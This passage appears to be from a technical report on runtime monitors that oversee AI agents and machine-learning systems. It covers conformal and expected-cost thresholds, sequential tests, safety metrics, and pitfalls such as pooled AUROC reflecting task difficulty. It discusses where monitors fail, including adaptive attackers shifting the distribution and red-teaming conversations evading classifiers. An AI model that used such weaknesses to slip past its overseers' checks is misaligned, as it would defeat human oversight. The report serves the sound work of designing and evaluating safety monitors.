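*CORA* (2026), a system that supervises agents operating mobile phones, limits the rate at which harmful actions go ahead. It gives each proposed action a risk score, lets the action proceed if the score is low enough, and uses conformal risk control to choose the cut-off. The paper describes a 1% limit as ensuring that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But its formula divides the number of harmful actions that proceed by the total number proposed, including those the system blocks. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and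 the system lets 100 proceed, 10 of those 100, or 10%, could be harmful without exceeding the limit. The limit also has no effect when violations are already rarer than it allows. The refund agent breaks its rule in 0.1% of tasks, so it would meet a 1% limit without a monitor.

Conformal risk control also requires that moving the threshold in one direction never increases the error. False alarms and missed violations each meet this requirement separately, but a measure that combines them does not, because moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this property the method can fail by an arbitrarily large amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on the chosen threshold being stable when one case is added or removed, which offers a way to extend the method to other kinds of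 error.

### Results on mathematics and harmful conversations

Schirmer and colleagues first tested their monitor on MATH, a set of mathematical problems, and counted a wrong final answer as a violation. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B, a smaller and older model, solved 26%. The safety score was a process reward model's estimate of the probability that each step was correct. The researchers varied the limit on false alarms from 5% to 50% and repeated the experiment ten times. Conformal risk control kept the average false-alarm rate within the limit, and the confidence bound held with the promised probability. As expected, conformal risk control detected more of the wrong solutions than the confidence bound did.

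They then replaced the process reward model with Mistral's own token probabilities, scoring each step by its least probable token. With the false-alarm limit near 30%, monitors using the process reward model detected over 90% of the wrong solutions, while those using token probabilities detected about 50%. An uninformative score would have detected about 30%, so the token probabilities were informative, but much less so than the process reward model. A 30% limit is also very high. For the refund agent, it would permit almost 30,000 false alarms a day.

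The other two experiments concerned harmful text. The first used Anthropic's Red Teaming data, in which people tried over several turns to make a model produce harmful content and rated how well they had succeeded. Llama Guard provided a score after each turn. The second used single responses from FineHarm, scored by a classifier that Li et al. had trained for that data. False alarms stayed within the limit in both experiments. The detection rate was close to 100% on FineHarm but stayed below 80% on the Red Teaming conversations, whatever the limit.

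Schirmer and colleagues conclude that the monitor can only be as good as the score it uses. The FineHarm result is a best case, because the classifier was trained on examples from the same collection. The Red Teaming experiment is closer to the situation of a company that buys a general safeguard classifier and applies it to its own policy.

### One threshold or a sequential test

A single threshold ignores the order of the scores and the difference between one bad step and a steady decline. Sadhuka and colleagues' method, e-valuator, uses the whole sequence. After each step it computes

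M = (probability of the scores so far if the run will fail) / (probability of the scores so far if it will succeed).

If both probabilities were exactly right, the monitor could warn when M reached 1/α, and the false-alarm rate would stay below α however long the run lasted. For a 5% limit the threshold is 20, the same threshold that Richter and colleagues' test for shifts in behaviour applies to the gambler's wealth. In practice e-valuator has to learn the ratio from calibration data, with a separate small model for each step, and errors in the estimate can break the guarantee. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore recommend using a second set of calibration runs to set the threshold on M, much as with the upper confidence bound.

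Bayes' rule shows how M relates to a judge's score. If q is the probability of success given all the scores so far, and π is the share of runs that succeed overall, then

M = ((1 − q) / q) × (π / (1 − π)).

For an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs, M reaches 20 when q falls to 0.31, but for one that succeeds in 26%, q must fall to 0.017.

If the judge's latest score equalled q, M would depend on that score alone. A threshold on M would then be equivalent to a threshold on the score, so the two monitors would warn at the same time. The sequential test can therefore improve on a single threshold only when earlier scores contain information that the latest one lacks.

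The two groups reached different conclusions about which works better. On HotpotQA with a limit of 40%, Sadhuka and colleagues reported these results:

| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, threshold fixed at 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Sequential test, threshold from theory | 41% | 84% |
| Sequential test, calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |
| Judge's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

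The single calibrated threshold detected less than half as many failures as the calibrated sequential test. On MATH with a limit of 30%, the sequential test also stopped failing runs sooner, after 5.5 steps on average compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives.

Schirmer and colleagues found that the single threshold was competitive with the sequential tests. On MATH, their monitor with the confidence bound detected about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated sequential test. The sequential test with the threshold from theory detected the most at low false-alarm limits, but its false-alarm rate exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions. The calibrated sequential test detected more on the Red Teaming conversations, while the single thresholds detected more on FineHarm. The single thresholds warned earlier in all these experiments.

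The judges may explain much of the disagreement. In the HotpotQA result, the single threshold had a false-alarm rate of 12% when 40% was allowed, a much wider margin than a few hundred calibration runs should require. Sadhuka and colleagues' judge for tool-using agents gave its probabilities as text. If those took only a few values, as in Bista and colleagues' study, there may have been no threshold with a false-alarm rate between 12% and 40%. The sequential test combines several coarse scores, which produces many more distinct values, so it could get closer to the 40% limit. Schirmer and colleagues took probabilities directly from their verifiers, which gives a much finer scale.

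The findings on delay are harder to compare, because Sadhuka and colleagues measured it in steps, while Schirmer and colleagues measured it as the fraction of the run completed and left out missed violations. An operator whose verifier gives finely graded scores can reasonably start with a single threshold, which needs no extra models. If the scores are coarse or erratic, the sequential test is worth trying.

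### What the guarantee assumes

All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the cases in use come from the same distribution. Conformal risk control requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new safe run is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The high-probability guarantee also requires the cases to be independent. Bates and colleagues call a shared distribution "the only requirement", and the judge need not be accurate and may have been trained on quite different data. If the judge is poor, the false-alarm limit still holds, but the detection rate falls.

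The requirement is nevertheless hard for a deployed AI system to meet. New customers, a new version of the agent or an attacker who adapts to the monitor would each change the distribution, and false-alarm rates at calibrated thresholds have exceeded their limits on new data. The guarantee also depends on the labels. In the mathematics experiments, another language model, o3-mini, decided whether each answer was correct, so the limit applied to the answers it accepted.

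Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies to safe cases as a whole, not to each group. If 10% of the refund agent's customers write in a second language and the judge often misreads their conversations, the monitor could wrongly flag 20% of their acceptable tasks and 3.3% of everyone else's and still meet a 5% limit. Gao suggests setting a limit for each group, which would require enough safe cases from each to calibrate a separate threshold.

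## Setting the threshold by the cost of each error

The right limit on false alarms depends on their consequences, so the properties of an AI system alone can't justify a figure such as 5%. A company whose reviewers spend a minute on each false alarm can tolerate more of them than a company that stops a factory every time. Some designers therefore think a monitor should have no fixed error rate and should warn whenever the expected benefit of a warning exceeds its expected cost.

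Doctors face the same problem when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In the 1970s, Pauker and Kassirer worked out the probability of disease at which treating and waiting are equally good. Supporters justify this approach with expected utility theory, which *Rational decision making in medicine* describes as the only known theory of choice that meets every mathematical axiom of rationality.

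### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the probability that a case is a violation, given what the monitor has observed. A needless warning costs C. A justified warning has a net benefit of B, which is the loss it prevents minus the cost of handling it. Compared with staying silent, a warning is worth on average

p × B − (1 − p) × C.

This is positive when

p > C / (C + B).

Suppose reviewing one of the refund agent's tasks costs $5, and stopping a violation saves the company $2,000 after paying for the review. The monitor should warn when p, the probability of a violation, exceeds 5/2,005, which is about 0.25%, or one in 400. For tasks right at that threshold, about 399 of every 400 warnings would be false, but the one correct warning would save enough to pay for the rest. Elkan (2001) similarly argues in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can reasonably refuse a large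 card payment even when it is probably legitimate.

By this standard, the monitor from the start of the report, with its precision of 8.7%, is a very good investment. Its 95 correct warnings save $190,000 a day and its 999 false alarms cost $4,995.

C and B are each the difference between two outcomes, as *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) sets out. B compares a violation that triggers a warning with one that doesn't, so it depends on the intervention. If reviewers stop only half of the violations they see, B falls to about $1,000 and the threshold rises to 0.5%. If the money has already gone and can't be recovered, B is zero or less and no probability justifies a warning. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) uses similar reasoning to calculate a break-even false-alarm rate for robots.

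The costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because it annoys the customer. Approving a payment earns the bank 2% of the amount if it is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. The threshold therefore depends on the size of the payment:

| Payment | C | B | Refuse if the probability of fraud exceeds |
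|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $22 | $120 | 15.5% |
| $1,000 | $40 | $1,020 | 3.8% |
| $10,000 | $220 | $10,020 | 2.1% |

A single threshold for all payments would refuse too many small ones or too few large ones.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. One published set of loan data lists a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer, as forgone profit, instead of a gain of 1 for approving one. The threshold is still one in six, because the difference between refusing and approving is the same either way. But the mistake distorts the totals, so a designer who made it could choose the right threshold and still misreport how much the monitor was worth.

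### Where the base rate enters

The rule needs a probability, but many gap scores are not probabilities. Bayes' rule gives an equivalent condition that works for any score. With b for the base rate, the monitor should warn when

likelihood ratio > (C / B) × (1 − b) / b.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often violations produce the observed score than acceptable cases do. With a $5 review and a $2,000 benefit, the required ratio is:

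| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed for a warning |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 25 |
| 0.1% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 0.25 |

If violations are rare, the monitor generally needs strong evidence before it warns. But if the warning threshold is a 0.25% probability of violation and the base rate is 1%, it should warn even when the evidence slightly suggests no violation, because a randomly chosen task is already above the threshold.

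If a score is a well-calibrated probability in real use, it already includes the base rate, so its threshold stays at 0.25%. But test sets often contain far more violations than real use does. Suppose a company calibrates a judge on data in which half the tasks are violations, then uses it where the base rate is 0.1%. The required likelihood ratio of 2.5 corresponds to a score of 71% from this judge. If the company warned at 0.25% instead, it would review almost everything. Elkan gives a general formula for this correction, which assumes that violations and acceptable cases each look the same in use as they did in testing.

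*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the expected-cost rule to computer-security alerts, using calibrated probabilities. Its method also escalates very uncertain alerts that fall slightly below the threshold. If the probabilities were correct, this extra step would increase the expected cost, because the threshold already accounts for the high cost of a missed attack. The step makes sense only as protection against wrong probabilities.

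The base rate can change which operating point is best. If the refund agent's monitor had the same operating points as Naagarajan and Streif's detector, its net value over 100,000 tasks a day would be:

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Net value at a base rate of 0.1% | Net value at a base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57.6% | $90,225 | $1,127,250 |
| 10% | 63.2% | $76,450 | $1,214,500 |
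| 20% | 70.8% | $41,700 | $1,317,000 |

The strictest of the three settings is best at the lower base rate, and the loosest is best at the higher one, where reviewing every task would be better still, at $1,505,000. Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* expresses this as a slope on the ROC curve. Raising the false-alarm rate is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of false alarms adds more points of detection than the required likelihood ratio. Raising it from 5% to 10% adds 1.12 points of detection per point of false alarms, which is too few when the required ratio is 2.5 but more than enough when it is 0.25.

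### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Few people can put a price on a collision as easily as on a refund. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, keep safety and usefulness apart. They give each prediction a safety return, which expresses how safe its consequences are, and a mission return, which expresses how much of its task the system completes. Writing S and M for the average safety and mission returns, they define three measures:

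- Safety Gain = S(with the monitor) − S(without it)
- Residual Hazard = S(with perfect predictions) − S(with the monitor)
- Availability Cost = M(without the monitor) − M(with it)

Adding the first two cancels S(with the monitor) and leaves S(with perfect predictions) − S(without the monitor), which is the hazard of the unmonitored system. The two therefore measure how much of that hazard the monitor removes and how much it leaves.

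Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, of which 50 are wrong, and the monitor rejects 40 of the wrong predictions and 60 of the correct ones. In the simplest version, the safety return is 0 for a wrong prediction that the monitor accepts and 1 otherwise, while the mission return is 0 for a correct prediction that it rejects and 1 otherwise. The Safety Gain is then 40/1,000, or 0.04, the Residual Hazard is 10/1,000, or 0.01, and the Availability Cost is 60/1,000, or 0.06. The Safety Gain and Residual Hazard sum to 0.05, the classifier's error rate.

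Dividing the Safety Gain by 0.05 gives the detection rate, 80%, and dividing the Availability Cost by 0.95 gives the false-alarm rate, 6.3%. Unlike those rates, the measures include the base rate, so a designer can combine them directly with costs. This monitor is worth using if preventing one error is worth more than 1.5 needless rejections (0.06/0.04). Someone still has to decide how many needless rejections a prevented error is worth, because the measures don't determine that.

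### Three cases from 2022

Guerin and colleagues scored monitors in three settings and defined the returns differently in each. They used simple monitors to demonstrate the measures, so the scores are a poor guide to how well monitors perform today.

In the classification case, a network sorted small photographs into ten categories, and the researchers altered the brightness of test images. One monitor looked for unusual features inside the classifier. The other used features from an auto-encoder, a separate network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. When the returns depended on whether the classifier's predictions were correct, the results were:

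| Monitor | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-encoder features | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 |
| Classifier features | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 |

The auto-encoder monitor prevented more errors than the other monitor but rejected about twice as many correct predictions, so a designer who cared most about availability might have preferred the other one. When the returns depended on whether the monitor recognised altered images, the auto-encoder monitor had a much higher Safety Gain, and Guerin and colleagues judged its features better for that purpose. Defining the returns this way treats every altered image as a hazard, even if the classifier identifies it correctly.

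The figures in the table are easier to interpret once each kind of error has a cost. The monitor with classifier features flagged 23% of the wrong predictions and 23% of the correct ones, so its warnings carried no information about errors. It is never the best choice, although its lower Availability Cost made it look attractive. The auto-encoder monitor is worth using if preventing an error is worth between 1.65 and about 2.7 needless rejections. Above that range, it would be better to reject every prediction.

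The other two cases each scored a single monitor under two definitions. In the driving case, a simulated car had to stop for a pedestrian who stepped out between parked cars. The researchers degraded the car's camera images in 53 runs, and the monitor stopped the car when the image contrast was too low or when detected objects appeared implausibly. In the drone case, a network chose an emergency landing zone from aerial images. The monitor re-examined each candidate zone at full resolution and rejected any that contained a road or building.

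| Case and basis for the returns | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Share of hazard removed | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving: errors in each image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 76% | 0.065 |
| Driving: accidents and time moving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 50% | 0.800 |
| Drone: unsafe candidates | 0.805 | 0.195 | 81% | not applicable |
| Drone: zone finally selected | 0.108 | 0.212 | 34% | not applicable |

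Both monitors looked much better when judged by prediction errors than by consequences. In the driving case, a false alarm in one image had almost no effect on the result under the first definition but ended the run under the second. The second definition probably overstates the harm, since a real car could drive on after stopping, but the first clearly understates it. For the drone, rejecting a good landing zone could be dangerous. If no candidates remained, the drone opened its parachute wherever it was, so a false alarm could make the Safety Gain for that image negative, an effect that the simple count of correct and incorrect warnings left out.

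### Work since 2022

Other researchers have since applied the three measures to new systems. *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (2024) uses them to compare monitors for language models. For translation, it defines safety by BLEU, a measure of translation quality, so "hazard" there means a poor translation.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tested five monitors on road images. When they counted every missed object as a hazard, a monitor that guessed at random had the highest Safety Gain, 0.202, and one using a neural network had only 0.033. When they counted only misses that could cause a collision with a stopped car, the neural network had the highest Safety Gain, but its Availability Cost was 0.77. Salvi and colleagues favoured their own monitor, whose Availability Cost was only 0.03. But its Safety Gain on the dangerous misses was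 zero, which a monitor that never warned would have matched with no Availability Cost. They attribute the low gain to having already restricted the system to conditions in which it works reliably. The figures may not be fully reliable, because Safety Gain and Residual Hazard should have the same total for every monitor on the same images, and in the first comparison the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47.

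In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used the measures to see what each additional monitor contributes. Their system detects runways in images from a landing aircraft, and it made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images.

| What the monitors check | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
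| Detector's internal features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| Internal features and flight position | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| Both of these and image properties | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

The monitor of internal features rejected 1.65 correct results for every error it caught. When added, the check on flight position rejected about 4 further correct results for each extra error it caught, and the check on image properties rejected about 4.7. Together the monitors caught just under half of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

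### Objections to the expected-cost rule

Critics object that the costs are guesses. Provost and Fawcett acknowledge that people seldom know costs or base rates precisely and that both can change while a system is in use. Gao set a false-alarm limit in the experiments on agents' activations but did not measure the cost of false reviews or blocks. The cost of a needless warning may also rise with the number of warnings. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which tests monitors for agents that carry out authorised hacking, notes that too many escalations risk tiring the people who approve them. It recommends two operating points, one that keeps detection high with little computation and one that prioritises detection, and leaves the choice to the operator.

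A rough guess is often enough, however. If a review costs $5 and the base rate is 0.1%, the 5% setting is the best of the refund monitor's three for any benefit between about $434 and $4,460. The company's $2,000 estimate could therefore be four times the true benefit, or half of it, and the 5% setting would still be the right choice. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of whether to offer donated kidneys outside the usual order, evaluates its policies at seven cost ratios between 0.1 and 9, which correspond to thresholds from 91% down to 10%.

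Nixon and colleagues start from the probability instead and ask what cost ratio would justify acting. In their example, a patient has bacteria in her urine and a 6% chance of developing symptoms. Antibiotics are justified only if failing to treat her when she needs it is at least 16 times worse than treating her needlessly. They judge that it isn't that much worse, without quantifying either harm.

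The objection that rare catastrophes can dominate the sum is harder to answer. Suppose one violation in a million would also lead to a $1 billion loss. That adds $1,000 to the average benefit of catching a violation and lowers the threshold to 0.17%. If the rate is instead one in 100,000, the added benefit is $10,000 and the threshold falls to 0.04%. The agent's base rate of 0.1% lies between these thresholds, so the company should review only suspicious tasks under the first assumption, but under the second it would gain by reviewing all tasks rather than none. With 100 violations a day, the catastrophe would happen about once every 27 years under the first assumption and once every 2.7 years under the second. Most companies would see no such loss in their first year in either case, so they could not tell from early experience which assumption was right.

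The people affected by errors may also differ from the person who sets the threshold. If the refund company counts only its reviewers' time, a needless review costs $5. If it also counts the customer's inconvenience from the delay, valued at $20, the threshold should rise from 0.25% to 1.2%. A threshold based on everyone's costs can still be unfair, because the total is the same whether false alarms are spread evenly or fall mostly on one group of customers.

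Supporters of the rule reply that a fixed error rate has the same problems but makes them harder to see. For example, a strict limit on false alarms can delay correct warnings. *KAISEN* (2026) tested monitors that detect when a model for predicting patients' risk has become unreliable. In one group of tests, the strictest threshold produced no false alarms, but correct warnings came after an average of 5.25 batches of patients, compared with 1.25 at the loosest threshold. A faulty model would have continued to score patients during that delay. *KAISEN* therefore recommends weighing the clinical harm of delay against the burden of reviewing false alarms.

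Provost and Fawcett prove that an operating point can be optimal only if some combination of costs and base rate makes it so. An operator who chooses a point is therefore acting as if those costs were correct. Of the refund monitor's three settings, a 5% false-alarm rate is best at a base rate of 0.1% only if preventing a violation is worth between 87 and 892 needless reviews. If the base rate rose to 1% and the company kept the 5% limit, the implied value would fall to between 9 and 88 reviews. The company would then be treating each violation as about a tenth as serious, without having decided to. A company with too few reviewers may be unable to raise the limit at once, but it can use these figures to decide whether to hire more.

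## Do the scores track violations or something else?

Both ways of choosing a threshold depend on the gap score tracking violations. If the score instead tracks something that often accompanies violations, such as an unfamiliar image or a difficult task, no threshold can fix it. The monitor will raise false warnings when that feature appears without a violation and miss violations that occur without it.

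The answer differs for each view on measurement. The distance from a written rule should track violations by construction, so any mismatch must come from inaccurate readings or a badly written formula. A score for unusual behaviour can track violations only if violations tend to be rare, and rare behaviour is not always wrong. A conflict score should be as good as the norm model behind it, though Onnes and colleagues had no correct answers to test theirs against. A learned judge should reproduce the labels in its training data, but it may rely on anything that correlates with those labels, even if it is unrelated to the constraint. Most of the evidence concerns unusual inputs and learned scores.

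### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

Many monitors for image classifiers warn when an image differs from the training data, an approach called out-of-distribution detection. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is the wrong target because operators want to reject wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar images. Such a monitor raises a false alarm when the classifier is right about an unfamiliar image, and misses the error when the classifier is wrong about a familiar one.

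They illustrate the problem by brightening ordinary photographs. Their classifier labelled 93.7% of the originals correctly, and its accuracy fell as the brightness rose. Suppose half the images in use are originals and half are brightened, and a perfect detector flags exactly the brightened ones. The accuracies then imply these results:

| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Share of all errors detected | Precision for errors |
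|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 62% |

At factor 2, the detector makes no mistakes about which images are unusual, but four out of five of its warnings are about correct predictions. Somebody also has to decide whether an image at factor 2 counts as unusual, because the classifier's training data do not determine this.

Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect detector, one that flags every unusual image and no ordinary ones, on 27 sets of unusual images with two classifiers for each. When the unusual images showed objects that the classifier had never learned to name, every warning was correct, because the classifier had no correct label to give. But in most of these tests the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on ordinary images. When the unusual images were produced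 by blurring, brightening or deliberate attacks, the detector missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

They then ranked six real monitors by how well they detected unusual images and again by how well they detected errors, and the rankings differed. One monitor, which warns when an image's features fall outside the range in the training data, clearly had the highest detection rate for errors but did not stand out at detecting unusual images. A developer who compared monitors only on unusual images could have passed over it. Removing the training images that the classifier got wrong raised the detection rate of a simple version of this monitor from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at 68%. The gain is small, but it supports building the record of normal behaviour from correct behaviour only, as Naagarajan and Streif did with successful runs. *Can we Defend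 Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, also treats wrong predictions as what a monitor should detect.

The share of images that a monitor flags as unusual is also a poor guide to a classifier's overall accuracy. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on simulated radar images with heavy noise added. Their monitor measured the distance, in the classifier's last hidden layer, between each new image and the nearest training image. Across four classifiers, it flagged 48–92% of the simulated images without noise, on which accuracy stayed high, but only 16–32% of real radar images, on which accuracy was lower.

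Unusualness still helps predict errors somewhat. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that warned when a traffic-sign classifier's activations formed a pattern absent from training. It warned on 4.58% of ordinary test images, and the classifier was wrong on 54.54% of the images that triggered a warning. A usable classifier's overall error rate would be well below half, so an unfamiliar pattern did indicate a higher chance of error in this case.

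Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accepted a prediction only if it passed two thresholds, one on a score for unusual inputs and one on the classifier's confidence. Adding the score for unusual inputs helped considerably when the unusual images were very different from the training images, but hardly at all when they were similar. The small gains may be overstated, because the evaluation picks the best pair of thresholds on the test data, so adding a second score can never make the result worse, even if that score is useless. In another test, a training method that made a classifier better at recognising handwritten digits as unusual also made its confidence a worse guide to its own errors on ordinary photographs.

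A score can also fail to measure how unusual an input is. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A common distance score separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. The classifier had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped. Li, Lu and colleagues also object to scores based on the classifier's uncertainty, because these are high for ordinary but ambiguous images. This may be an advantage in a monitor meant to catch errors, since the classifier is more likely to mislabel an ambiguous image.

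### Stated reasoning and planned driving

Some driving models write down what they intend to do before planning the car's path, so a monitor can also compare the plan with the stated intention. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 writes a sentence such as "Nudge left to overtake the lead vehicle" and then plans the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested whether a monitor can detect plans that don't match the stated reasoning, and whether such plans are unsafe.

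They collected 150 pairs of reasoning and plan from simulations that NVIDIA had rebuilt from real drives. Human annotators first judged the reasoning alone and rejected 50 cases. In 43 of these, the reasoning relied on something the camera images did not support. Of the remaining 100 plans, the annotators labelled 26 inconsistent with the reasoning and, separately, 9 unsafe.

The three monitors differ in what they compare:

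- The rule-based monitor uses a dictionary of 200 phrases to turn the reasoning into standard actions, does the same for the plan with limits on speed, acceleration and curvature, and warns if they don't match.
- The coordinate-based monitor gives a learned judge the reasoning and the plan's coordinates. The judge scores their consistency from 1 to 5, and the monitor warns at 2 or below.
- The lane-aware monitor also tells the judge where the car would be relative to its lane.

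The table gives results for the two judge-based monitors, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, and for two simple monitors that ignore the reasoning. It also includes the human labels of inconsistency, treated as if they were a monitor for unsafe plans.

| Monitor | Precision for inconsistent plans | Detection rate for inconsistent plans | Precision for unsafe plans | Detection rate for unsafe plans |
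|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 41% | 35% | 9% | 22% |
| Coordinate-based judge | 55% | 69% | 15% | 56% |
| Lane-aware judge | 84% | 81% | 28% | 78% |
| Human labels of inconsistency | not applicable | not applicable | 27% | 78% |
| Unusual camera images | not applicable | not applicable | 16% | 33% |
| Another road user within two seconds' reach | not applicable | not applicable | 11% | 44% |

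Without lane information, the judge often responded to the shape of the road. In one case, the reasoning was to nudge left around a rubbish bin, but the plan ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, so the coordinate-based monitor warned. The road curved right, and the car moved left within its lane, as stated. The lane-aware monitor correctly accepted the plan.

A monitor can detect inconsistency well without detecting danger well. Even the human labels of inconsistency had a precision of only 27% for unsafe plans, because 19 of the 26 inconsistent plans were safe. Inconsistency does carry information about safety, since 27% is three times the base rate of 9% and only 2 of the 74 consistent plans were unsafe. A perfect consistency monitor would still miss those two, because in both the car planned to do exactly what it had stated.

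The 78% detection rate is based on only nine unsafe plans, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 97%. Yu and colleagues therefore selected 15 more unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, 10 of which were inconsistent with the reasoning. The judge-based monitors flagged 7–10 of the 15, depending on the judge, but the lane information no longer gave a clear advantage. The labels for the hazardous scenes were also less certain, since a second annotator agreed on consistency in only 14 of 18 cases.

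A more serious limit is that annotators had already removed the unreliable reasoning. Of the 17 unsafe plans in the full set of 150, 8 came with reasoning that the annotators had rejected. A monitor in a real car would have to detect such reasoning itself, or it might approve a dangerous plan because it matched a dangerous intention.

### How task difficulty inflates a pooled AUROC

For language-model agents, a score can appear to detect failing runs when it really detects difficult tasks. Researchers usually pool runs from many tasks and compute one AUROC over all of them, which compares every failed run with every successful one. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show what this does with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It failed the easier task once and the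 harder one nine times. Suppose a score ignores the runs and gives every attempt at the easier task 0.1 and every attempt at the harder one 0.9. The 10 failed and 10 successful runs form 100 pairs:

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Ranked correctly, with ties counting half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Easier task | 81 | 81 |
| Harder task | Harder task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easier task | Easier task | 9 | 4.5 |
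| Easier task | Harder task | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 90 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within either task it is 0.50, because all ten attempts have the same score.

In this example, 18% of the pairs compare runs of the same task. Real benchmarks contain hundreds or thousands of tasks, which makes the share far smaller. If w is the share of pairs from the same task and the same model,

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across all other pairs).

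In the main benchmarks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, w was at most 0.068%. At that value, a monitor that went from random to perfect ranking within tasks, with no change elsewhere, would raise its pooled AUROC by about 0.0003.

The comparison of the two measures covers 80,036 runs in which three Llama 3 models tried to resolve software issues. The within-task figures compare only runs by the same model on the same task.

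| What the score uses | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the model on the task, ignoring the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| The run's first 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| The run's first 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| The run's first 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| The run's first 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Rebuilt monitor from *Automata from Agent Traces*, first turn | 0.565 | 0.507 |

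Other monitors gave similar results on 67,074 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder. EarlyEval, a published tool for predicting an agent's success, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had acted, when its scores could only have reflected the task. Its within-task AUROC was 0.50 at that point and stayed below 0.58 even at the end of the run. Dubey's monitor had a pooled AUROC between 0.44 and 0.55 for the first thirty steps, and its within-task AUROC later reached 0.55–0.57.

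Probes on the agent's activations did no better early in a run. On two more sets of runs, their average within-task AUROC was 0.509 and 0.513, although the same activations showed almost exactly how long the run had lasted and which software project it involved. On one of these sets, a baseline that used only the run's length so far had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at every point tested, but its within-task AUROC was about 0.50.

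Run length can also affect a monitor's score through the choice of when to test it. *Automata from Agent Traces* tested its monitor after 25% of each run, but an operator cannot tell when a run is 25% complete without knowing its final length. The rebuilt monitor had an AUROC of 0.630 when tested at that point and 0.566 when tested after a fixed number of turns, which covered about as much of the run. Final length alone had an AUROC of 0.614.

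Runs can still contain warning signs. For the Llama models, the within-task AUROC rose steadily as the run went on, even among runs that lasted at least ten turns. Failures by weaker models were also easier to predict. Across 17 models on another benchmark, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, but if the pattern holds, a monitor that works on today's agent may become less accurate when a better model replaces it.

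### Weak models and bad runs

Holding the task fixed is not enough if the runs come from different models. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, used 3,492 runs in which seven recent models each attempted 500 software issues once. Their within-issue pairs therefore always compare two models, and a score can rank them well by recognising the weaker one. They trained simple text classifiers on the runs without giving them the issue or the model's name, and compared them with scores that ignored what the agent did. These are the results for runs still going after 20 steps:

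| What the score uses | Pooled AUROC | Within-issue AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the issue for 16 other models | 0.924 | 0.500 |
| Identity of the model | 0.567 | 0.724 |
| Identity of the model and length so far | 0.607 | 0.648 |
| Text of the last 8 steps | 0.624 | 0.604 |
| Text of all steps so far | 0.630 | 0.610 |

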